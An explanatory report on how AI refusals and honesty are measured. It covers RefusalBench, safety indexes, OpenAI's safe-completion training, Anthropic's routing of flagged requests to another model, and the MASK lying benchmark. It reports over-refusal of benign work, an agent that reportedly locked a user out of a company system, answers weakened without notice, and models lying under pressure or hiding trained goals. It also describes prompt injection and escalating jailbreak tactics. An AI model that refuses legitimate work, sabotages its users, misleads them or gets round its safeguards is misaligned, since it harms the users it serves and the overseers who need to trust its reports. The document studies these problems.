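| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks eighth on the first measure, where it looks almost indifferent to risk. It rises to second place on the other measure, among the most selective models in the test. Anyone who thinks a research assistant should help with legitimate work on dangerous targets will find the second description more accurate.

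The control version also has a weakness, because its two sets of prompts no longer match. The control prompts come from different templates and state a harmful goal, so a model can score well by reacting to that goal alone. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is harder. However, they rank models by the control version on their leaderboard and call it the paper's headline metric there, so a leaderboard score and a score from the paper's main analysis may not measure the same thing.

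GPT-5.4 Mini is the only model that does much better on the dual-use version. Weidener and colleagues conclude that recognising obvious danger and distinguishing levels of risk are separate abilities. Part of the gap may come from the different ways the replies were labelled. Judge models labelled the dual-use replies and classed 14.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's as indirect refusals. A phrase search, which tends to miss such refusals, labelled the control replies.

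Under either version, Grok comes first, and Kimi and Opus 4.7 lose most of their score to refusals of benign requests. The order of the models in between depends on which refusals one considers justified. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that settling this for the borderline tier would require independent experts to judge whether each refusal was warranted, which they did not attempt.

### The provider effect

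The largest difference in RefusalBench is between Anthropic's models and most of the others. Anthropic's four models together refused 43.8% of benign prompts, 93.1% of borderline ones and all dual-use ones. The other companies' models refused 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2%, respectively. Kimi K2.6 is an exception, with a higher overall refusal rate than any Anthropic model.

Weidener and colleagues express the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a refusal are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a refusal rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 80% means odds of 4. After adjusting for task type and risk tier, they estimate that the odds of a refusal are 21.03 times as high for an Anthropic model as for the others.

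The adjusted odds ratio of about 21 compares odds, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's models refuse 21 times as often. On benign prompts they refused 3.4 times as often, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 5. The odds ratio is about 68 on borderline prompts and has no finite value in the dual-use tier, where they refused everything. Because the gap varies so much between tiers, a single figure summarizes it poorly. Excluding the dual-use tier lowers the adjusted estimate to 12.91.

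The width of the 95% confidence interval depends on what the analysis treats as an independent observation. The interval runs from 14.58 to 30.34 if replies are clustered by prompt, and from 5.70 to 77.55 if they are clustered by model. The wider interval is the better guide because the comparison is between Anthropic's models and others, and the study has only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, even though they produced thousands of replies. (The analysis excludes NVIDIA's Nemotron, which was added to the test later.) Even the lower end of the wider interval is a large effect.

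The comparison covers everything between the researcher's request and the reply, including any filters. Filters produced all of the Anthropic models' refusals to the control prompts, and the vast majority of their refusals in the smaller test with alternative system prompts. The researchers also reached Anthropic's models through the company's own API, but reached the others through two intermediary services, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock. So the odds ratio describes the responses customers get through these particular services, and it can't show how the models would behave without their filters. The jump in refusals with Opus 4.7 may also reflect a new filter rather than a change in the model's training.

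Weidener and colleagues assign the reason "safety policy" to filtered replies by rule, without asking a judge. This may partly explain why nearly all of Anthropic's refusals have that label, which makes the pattern weaker evidence for this reading.

The developer's home region explained much less. Benign refusal rates did not differ significantly between American and Asian models (p = 0.393). The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, since both groups contain models near the top and the bottom of the table. Mistral Large 3 was the only European model.

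Refusal rates varied with the type of task even when the target was benign. Before the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked eight types of task by how directly someone could use the output. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign prompts for the lowest-ranked type and 100.0% for the highest, although the highest had only three benign prompts. Refusal rates follow the ranking less closely than the paper reports, since its published rates give a rank correlation of 0.88 rather than 0.976. In the borderline tier, Anthropic's models refused 35.0% of requests to write analysis code and 100.0% of every other type. A model's overall refusal rate could therefore be a poor guide to how often it will refuse a particular type of task.

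The paper also contrasts Anthropic's models with DeepSeek R1, whose pattern of refusals across the prompts correlates negatively with theirs. Weidener and colleagues describe this as two irreconcilable ways of deciding what to refuse. In the main table, however, R1 refused only about two of some 700 requests, too few to establish any pattern. A supplementary note gives a much higher rate, 11.9% on benign prompts, presumably because that figure includes replies that were cut off or off topic. The contrast may therefore reflect failed output more than R1's reasons for refusing.

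### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. Four of the evaluations are the company's versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals. RefusalBench has no such test, so a high score there doesn't show that a model would still refuse when someone disguises a request.

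The index avoids much of the dispute over which requests a model should refuse by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm and weapons. Industry partners helped choose these harms. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It plans to add such areas later.

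Restricting an index to condemned harms makes refusals of its harmful prompts easier to defend as correct, but the index then can't measure how models handle disputed requests, where they differ most. In RefusalBench, eight models refused at least 95% of the plainly dangerous control prompts, yet their refusal rates on borderline prompts ranged from 2.6% to 97.0%.

The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because of the severity of the harms. For an ordinary weighted average, the formula is:

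score = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × compliance rate on harmless requests

With w at one half, the score equals (J + 1)/2 and ranks models as Youden's J does. A larger w favours stricter models. As an illustration, setting w to two thirds and using RefusalBench's benign and dual-use rates gives Grok 4.20 a score of 0.868 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 0.892. Grok ranks higher under J, but Sonnet overtakes it once w exceeds about 0.62. With w still at two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 0.667, slightly more than Kimi K2.6 at 0.664, and a model that answered everything would score 0.333. The choice of w is therefore a judgement about which error matters more, and readers need to know it before they compare scores.

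Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could obtain, but a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter may get more protection than the index suggests. A gap between closed and open models also doesn't show that the closed models are better trained.

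For this reason Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which can change the refusal rate considerably. In Jordan's test, described earlier, Claude Opus 5 has a refusal rate of 20.7% if both filter blocks and the model's own refusals are counted. The cloud provider Ubicloud excludes blocked prompts from its calculation and reports them separately, which would give 11.5%. The lower figure reflects only the model's own behaviour, but it covers only the prompts that the filter let through, which are probably less alarming than the ones it stopped. It therefore can't be compared directly with the rate of a model that has no filter. Ubicloud's overall safety score averages five measures, none of which is over-refusal.

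Whether a request ends in a refusal can even depend on the tester's settings. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 through the API returned a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback that sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, while others wanted to measure what a customer would receive. When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten capability tests, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. Without the fallback, those tasks could have counted as refusals.

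### Over-refusal figures in system cards

Developers report their own refusal tests in system cards, documents published with a new model that describe how the company evaluated it. These over-refusal rates can't be used to rank companies, because each company chooses its own prompts. Everyday questions rarely trigger a refusal, while questions about hacking or dangerous biology often do. A company that tests everyday questions could truthfully report a rate close to zero for a model that refuses most benign requests in protein design. Companies can also differ in whether they include filters in the test, which system prompt they use, and whether they count a partial answer as a refusal.

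In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that developers generally reported results on a narrow set of safety tests, which differed from company to company. They cite a review by Röttger and colleagues that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers and other evaluators had used only 12 of these on the leading models. Companies also differ in how much detail they publish. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, contrasts the card's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro. It criticises both companies, Google more than Anthropic, for describing tests without giving the results.

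A refusal rate from a system card is more useful for comparing two models from the same company, if the company used the same prompts and settings for both. Even then, a new filter can change the rate without any change in the model.

Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks, including XSTest, on 24 models for a leaderboard, which removes the differences in prompts and settings that make system cards hard to compare. The leaderboard has since grown, and it supplied the 81 models' replies in the Stanford dataset. XSTest has been run on more models under the same conditions than any other over-refusal test, but it is saturated, so it now does little to show which of the best models is more selective.

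## Refusing outright and answering in part

A refusal rate counts each reply as either a refusal or not. But for several years developers have trained models to respond to risky requests in ways that fall between outright refusal and full help, such as explaining an objection or answering only the safe part. Some systems now also pass the request to a less capable model. A model working through a long task on its own may have to decline partway through.

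### From evasion to explained objections

Some early assistants learned to be evasive because the people who rated their replies preferred evasion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. When Anthropic used this method, its crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often declined to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep evading for the rest of the conversation.

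The same researchers proposed a remedy in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model first criticised and revised its own replies using a short list of written principles. A model then replaced crowdworkers in judging which of two replies was less harmful. The researchers wanted a harmless assistant that would respond to harmful requests by explaining its objections. Such a reply is still a refusal, but the user learns the reason and can respond to it.

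For GPT-4, OpenAI developed rule-based rewards, which break a safety policy into simple statements about a reply, such as that it apologises or judges the user. A model checks each statement. This allowed OpenAI to train different kinds of refusal for different requests. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for someone who asks about self-harm, also acknowledges the person's distress. Weidener and colleagues have since used "soft refusal" to mean partial answers and deflections.

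OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 learned to consult the written policy before answering, but they still had to choose between complying and refusing. A small change in a request's wording could change their decision. OpenAI gave o3 two requests for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge. o3 supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

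### How safe completion works

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method's two-stage training teaches the model to keep its reply safe, rather than to classify the request as safe or unsafe.

In the first stage, the new model learns from examples. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, which has its own written policy. A reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes the unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains the new model on the rest, with the policy text deleted from the prompts. The new model has to learn the policy well enough to apply it without being shown it.

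The examples show three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts the content without prohibiting it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If the model can't safely answer any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to each prompt, and two reward models, which are models trained to score text, rate every reply from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it. Minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the reply does what the user asked. It can also be high if the reply supports the user's underlying goal in another way, for example with a well-explained refusal and a useful alternative. The reward for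 reply i is the product of the two scores:

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

The scores below are invented to show how this works for the pyrotechnics request.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| No figures, but advice on which standards and data sheets to consult | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A fuller explanation with one mildly sensitive detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

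Multiplying the scores prevents a dangerous reply from earning a reward by being useful. If OpenAI averaged them instead, the reply with all the figures would receive 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal at 0.55. Multiplying also gives a safe reply a higher reward if it offers more than a bare refusal. GPT-5's actual reply to the pyrotechnics request resembles the third row. It declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

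The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which can score a sufficiently helpful reply with a small violation higher than one with no violation, even though OpenAI describes the aim as maximum helpfulness with strict adherence to the policy. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline content.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to suit the new method. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice on wrongdoing. The new one prohibits replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or solving a practical problem. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques. But if a user expresses harmful intent, such as "I want to blow up this building", the model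 should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

OpenAI compared safe completion with refusal training in two pairs of models. The first pair, similar to o4-mini, differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

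Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model classified the intent behind each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and labelled each reply safe or unsafe. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4. The table shows how the results changed from refusal training to safe completion.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
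|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points |

GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher than o3 on helpfulness for all three kinds of intent. The controlled pair is better evidence for the method. In that pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts but not on malicious ones, and the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Much of the 10-point gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking may therefore come from other differences between the two models.

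The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that teaches the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3, so a model can gain two points by adding alternatives to its refusals without answering any more requests. The scale also rewards much the same qualities as the training did.

OpenAI showed 3 to 5 outside reviewers paired replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins, 90% to 85% on safety and 56% to 32% on helpfulness. These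 ratings are only a partial check because they cover one category of request.

Safe completion also made the remaining failures less severe. OpenAI tested this on 620 prompts related to biological risk, using a grader that rated harm without reference to the policy. Of the unsafe replies from o3, 42.7% could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so its lower share of severe failures was not the result of adding many mild ones.

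Other developers have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI cites the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic says it prefers the more helpful of the replies that comply with its policy.

### Models that hedge but help

In RefusalBench, their protein-design test, Weidener and colleagues used a compliance scale that separates partial answers from full ones. At the highest risk level, where requests have a research purpose but involve dangerous proteins, 9 of 18 leading models refused fewer than half the requests and partially answered at least 10%, a pattern they call "hedge-but-help". The table shows five of the nine models, with Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and Amazon Nova Pro for comparison. The remaining replies were off topic, cut off or empty.

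| Model | Refused or deflected | Answered in part | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 36.2% | 59.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 6.8% | 32.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 14.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.3% | 2.1% | 96.2% |

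Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview usually answered these requests in part, but a count with only two categories doesn't show this. The model complied with 80.5% of the requests if partial answers count as compliance, and refused 81.3% if they count as refusals.

Studies usually count partial answers as compliance. This makes Gemini look similar to MiniMax M2.7, because their refusal rates are similar, but MiniMax answered in full four times as often. It also makes Gemini look far more permissive than Grok, although both answered 16.2% of the requests in full.

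Across all RefusalBench prompts, models rank almost the same whether or not partial answers count as refusals (rank correlation 0.997). The choice matters more on the highest-risk prompts, where counting partial answers as refusals moves DeepSeek R1 from last to eleventh among the 19 models.

Weidener and colleagues also report that the nine models gave significantly more partial answers than the two that rarely refused or hedged. This test adds no information, because they had already used the rate of partial answers to separate the two groups.

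The hedging is less clearly a response to danger. The nine models gave 540 partial answers to the highest-risk prompts, and the judges attributed only 175 of them (32.4%) to a concern about safety, misuse or biosecurity. The others may have been incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as missing information. In the published totals for the original 18 models, which include Llama but not Nemotron, partial answers and deflections make up 22.5% of replies to benign prompts and 23.2% of replies to the highest-risk ones, after excluding open refusals and unusable replies. This comparison is rough, because excluding refusals removes the strictest models from the highest-risk group, but it suggests that some of these models may hedge about protein design whatever the target.

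The test included two OpenAI models, both newer than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 openly refused 87.2% of the highest-risk requests and rarely gave a partial answer, while GPT-5.4 Mini openly refused only 27.2% and otherwise mostly deflected or gave partial or full answers. OpenAI may still use safe completion despite GPT-5.5's high refusal rate. A reply that declines and then offers alternatives can still count as an open refusal, and an outside filter may have stopped some requests before the model could answer, as often happened in the tests by Wintermute and colleagues.

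### When a partial answer is better than a refusal

A partial answer is better for the user than a refusal if the part they receive is useful and they can see what is missing. For example, someone preparing a licensed firework display can act on advice to consult the igniter's data sheet. A partial answer can be worse than a refusal if the model presents it as complete, because the user then has no reason to look elsewhere.

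This risk grows when software uses the reply. Researchers have begun to connect language models to protein-design tools, with the model planning the work and each program's output feeding into the next. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step stops the process. They cite a test by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. A refusal is a serious setback but easy to notice, whereas an incomplete set of parameters might pass to the next program and produce a flawed design that nobody questions.

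Whether a partial answer is safer depends on what the model leaves out. Weidener and colleagues describe partial answers ranging from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information. A disclaimer doesn't make a complete protocol less dangerous. The researchers did not examine the content of the 540 partial answers, so their data can't show how many would help someone cause harm.

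OpenAI's severity results suggest that training a model to leave out operational detail can reduce harm when the model makes a mistake, but those tests scored only single replies. OpenAI notes that people trying to get around safeguards often begin with an innocent-looking discussion and then press for specifics. A partial answer gives them more to build on than a bare refusal does. This supports refusing outright when the user has stated a harmful purpose, as OpenAI's policy requires. The argument is much weaker for ambiguous requests, most of which may come from people with ordinary reasons to ask.

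### Handing the request to another model

Anthropic adopted another substitute for refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers checked whether requests involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". The method relies on the older model being less capable and therefore unable to give much dangerous help. Opus also has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

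Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a switch occurred. Its current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, describes how this works for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The app reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, after which the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation.

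The replacement model now depends on the subject. Opus 5 handles flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models, while Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive hacking. Anthropic had at first weakened replies about language-model development without telling users, before the outcry that Willison reported. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are still blocked outright, and no second model answers them.

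At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session may contain many requests, and the average hides large differences between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 at the time, so a biologist could expect a switch in almost every working session. The figure predates changes to the classifiers. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

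Users can turn off automatic switching in the apps. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic charges API users for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those about biology. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges in the areas where false alarms are rarest.

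### Refusals in the middle of a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with permission to change files, run programs or manage accounts. If it concludes partway through that it shouldn't continue, it can stop and tell the user. It may also be able to interfere with the user's work.

In November 2026, an agent reportedly locked someone at a startup out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours. In response, hadad (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* that a refusing agent should only stop and notify the user. hadad would leave it to the model's provider to decide whether to ban the account or, in severe cases, inform the authorities. The post gives two other examples of a "destructive refusal": leaving notes that prevent other copies of the agent from finishing the task, and switching to a weaker model during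 an attack.

The main argument is that developers train refusals like any other behaviour, and a model that learns to sabotage users whenever it disapproves of them may not confine this to the cases its developers had in mind. False alarms make the problem worse. For example, hadad imagines an agent that mistakes routine maintenance at a hospital for an attack and locks the medical records. Developers train models to hold firm when a user argues with a refusal, so the staff might be unable to talk the agent out of it.

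Attackers could also exploit an agent that locks out users who appear to be doing something terrible, by planting a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. Serious criminals can run the agent in an isolated environment where it has nothing important to lock. Lockouts would therefore mostly harm legitimate users.

The example of switching to a weaker model applies to Anthropic's design. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in a web page or document, a technique called prompt injection. If the hidden text is about hacking, it may trigger the switch, and the weaker model may be easier to fool. Anthropic confirms that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a block. The post cites no case in which an attacker has exploited this. Turning off automatic switching would prevent it because the conversation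 would pause instead, which is close to what hadad recommends.

In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (2026), simeon_c, a co-founder of the person who was locked out, blames the safeguards for the incident. He argues that training a model to resist persistent attempts at misuse makes it paranoid about anything close to a forbidden subject. He predicts that agents will act against their users more often as tasks get closer to hacking, and proposes testing this with a graded series of prompts. He would remove most cybersecurity safeguards and keep the classifiers for biological risk. His explanation is a hypothesis based on one incident, and he reports no experiment that would separate it from other explanations, such as an agent misreading its instructions.

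The case for stopping doesn't depend on that hypothesis. hadad considers safeguards necessary and objects only to how some agents refuse. Stopping can still do damage, for example if an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system and deleted the originals. A useful notice would therefore list the steps the agent has completed and describe the state of the system, so that someone else can finish the work or undo it.

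## Declining to answer and lying

A model can withhold the ignition energy of a firework display from a user by declining to give it or by stating a false figure. Either way, the user doesn't get the right number, but a false figure also gives them a wrong one to act on. Tests of honesty therefore need a rule for scoring replies that assert nothing. MASK, a test that Anthropic reports in its system cards, scores such replies as highly as truthful ones.

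### Lying, misleading, withholding and declining

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher James Edwin Mahon's definition of lying, which is making a statement one believes to be false, intending the hearer to accept it as true. A model that learned the wrong figure for an igniter and repeats it is therefore mistaken rather than lying. If the model believes the figure is X but gives Y, intending the user to accept it, it has lied even if Y later turns out to be correct.

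A speaker can also mislead with true statements. A model asked whether an igniter is safe for children might reply that thousands of families buy one every summer, and let the user wrongly conclude that it is safe. Withholding, or keeping back something one knows, misleads only if the hearer has reason to think that nothing is missing.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) why hearers usually have reason to think a speaker has told them enough. People in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating, which includes saying as much as the exchange requires. A speaker who quietly says less may mislead, because the hearer still assumes cooperation. But a speaker can also opt out by making it plain that they are unwilling to say more. An open refusal does this, while a deflection or an incomplete answer presented as complete quietly breaks the rule.

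Applying these definitions to a language model raises the question of whether a program has beliefs or intentions at all. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study of lie detectors, leave intention out. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whatever purpose the statements serve. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

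- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts it once the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise.
- The model has learned a body of text that it could not have learned well without taking the statement to be true.

This makes lies easier to identify, but it excludes true statements that mislead. A deflection or a silently weakened answer would count as honest if every sentence in it was true.

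### Three ways a refusal can deceive

When a model openly refuses, it says little more than that it won't do the task. It can still deceive by adding something false. It can also avoid refusing openly by giving less help than it could and not saying so.

**Claiming inability.** "I can't help with that" is usually harmless, because "I can't" often means "I'm not allowed to", as when a bank clerk can't discuss another customer's account. "I have no information about igniters" can only be read as a claim about what the model knows. If the model would give that information to someone who asked in a different context, the claim is false, and the user may conclude that there is no point in asking elsewhere. Counting how often models cite inability doesn't show whether the claim is true.

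A reader can't tell from the reply alone whether the claim is true, because a model that lacks the figure and a model that is withholding it can write the same sentence. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a false statement of this kind an introspective falsehood, because identifying it requires knowing something about the model. They studied eight versions of an open-weight Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They tried to distinguish false denials from honest ones with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

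For five of the eight versions, the probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen false denial higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 50%. A simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC across the eight versions was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe.

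What a model believes about itself may also depend on the setting. One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might be said to believe it has no such goal when it talks to free users. If so, whether a model is lying when it claims it can't do a task could depend on the system prompt.

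**Giving a false reason.** Suppose an airline instructs its assistant not to discuss compensation for delays. "I can't discuss compensation here" is honest, although it doesn't explain why. "No compensation is available for delays" is a lie if the model knows otherwise, and a passenger who believes it may drop a valid claim. Software can also give a false reason without involving a model. For example, DeepSeek's "invalid request" error for blocked prompts could lead a developer to look for a mistake that isn't there. A model can also sincerely give a true reason that isn't what caused the refusal, and detecting that takes a different kind of test.

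**Silently weakening the answer** is the hardest of the three for a user to notice, because the reply looks ordinary and every sentence in it may be true. A safeguard briefly did this to Claude Fable 5's replies about developing language models. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the original *System Card* of June 9, 2026, and had replaced it by June 11, the date of the changelog in the revised *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026).

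Anyone who read the first version knew that some replies were weakened but couldn't tell which ones, so the disclosure was of little use to somebody relying on an answer. It is also unclear whether the model deceived anyone. If Anthropic's software altered a prompt before the model received it, the model may have answered the altered prompt as well as it could. In that case, any deception was the company's, and a test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs would not detect it.

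### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish standards for their models' behavior, and both treat declining as compatible with honesty. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic rules out lies, including white lies, and false impressions created through true statements or selective framing. Claude may decline a request without giving its reasons, but it must be open about declining and should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

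The late-2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec treats lying by commission and lying by omission as wrong by default. Lying by omission means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The model may keep confidential instructions secret, but it should not mislead users about whether they exist or why it is refusing. The table applies the two documents to the three cases.

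| Case | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming inability when able | Ruled out as a lie | Ruled out as a lie by commission |
| Giving a false reason | Claude may give no reason, but a false one is a lie | Ruled out explicitly |
| Weakening an answer in silence | Ruled out explicitly, as a form of dishonesty | Ruled out as a lie by omission, if the missing part matters to the user |

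These standards apply to the model's conduct and don't necessarily cover the software around it. Claude would have broken the constitution if it had decided by itself to weaken its answers the way Anthropic's safeguard did. A published standard also doesn't show how a model behaves. To find that out, researchers need a test that distinguishes lies from honest mistakes.

### How MASK identifies a lie

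Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) in March 2025. Developers had often reported scores on tests of factual accuracy as evidence of honesty, but a model with more factual knowledge can score higher on such tests without being more honest. MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with the same model's statements without that pressure.

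Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

1. The researchers send a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would be more persuasive if the facts were different.
2. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.
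3. A judge model reads each reply and records which answer to the proposition it commits to, if any. "Some people say" commits to nothing, while "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
4. A program compares the two results. If the statement under pressure matches the belief, the model was honest. If it contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the model committed to nothing under pressure, it was evasive.

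So a model that puts the poverty rate above 5% when asked neutrally but below 5% in the press statement has lied. The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the correct answer.

The pressure prompts come in six kinds. One kind concerns well-known facts. Another concerns facts that the system prompt gives the model privately, and these prompts don't need the neutral questions. The other four invite the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

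MASK doesn't test whether the model intends to deceive, the second half of Mahon's definition. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations in which the text could plausibly deceive somebody, and left out fiction, obvious role-play and matters of opinion. They also kept a prompt only if an AI had responded to it with a falsehood. Because they selected prompts for producing lies, the lying rates are weak evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use.

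The researchers checked the judge by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the automatic result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. In a second check, they asked GPT-4o after each reply whether it had answered truthfully, using a prompt meant to remove the earlier pressure. Its answers agreed with MASK's label in 83.6% of the cases MASK had classed as honest or lying. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. With errors of this size, a gap of one or two points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

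### How often models lied

The researchers used 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public and 500 held back to detect models that had trained on the public ones. They report testing 30 models, although their full results list 32. In the main table, which covers ten leading models of early 2025, lying rates range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. According to the paper's text, no model shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, but the full results list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 47.6%.

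Ren and colleagues also sent most models each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied at least once. Under this count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and GPT-4o's from 44.5% to 63.0%. As with refusals, sampling one reply per prompt can miss much of what a model will do when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

Developers now run MASK on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on 904 of the public prompts than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's written reasoning identified these claims as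 false, but the model complied on the grounds that the text was low in harm.

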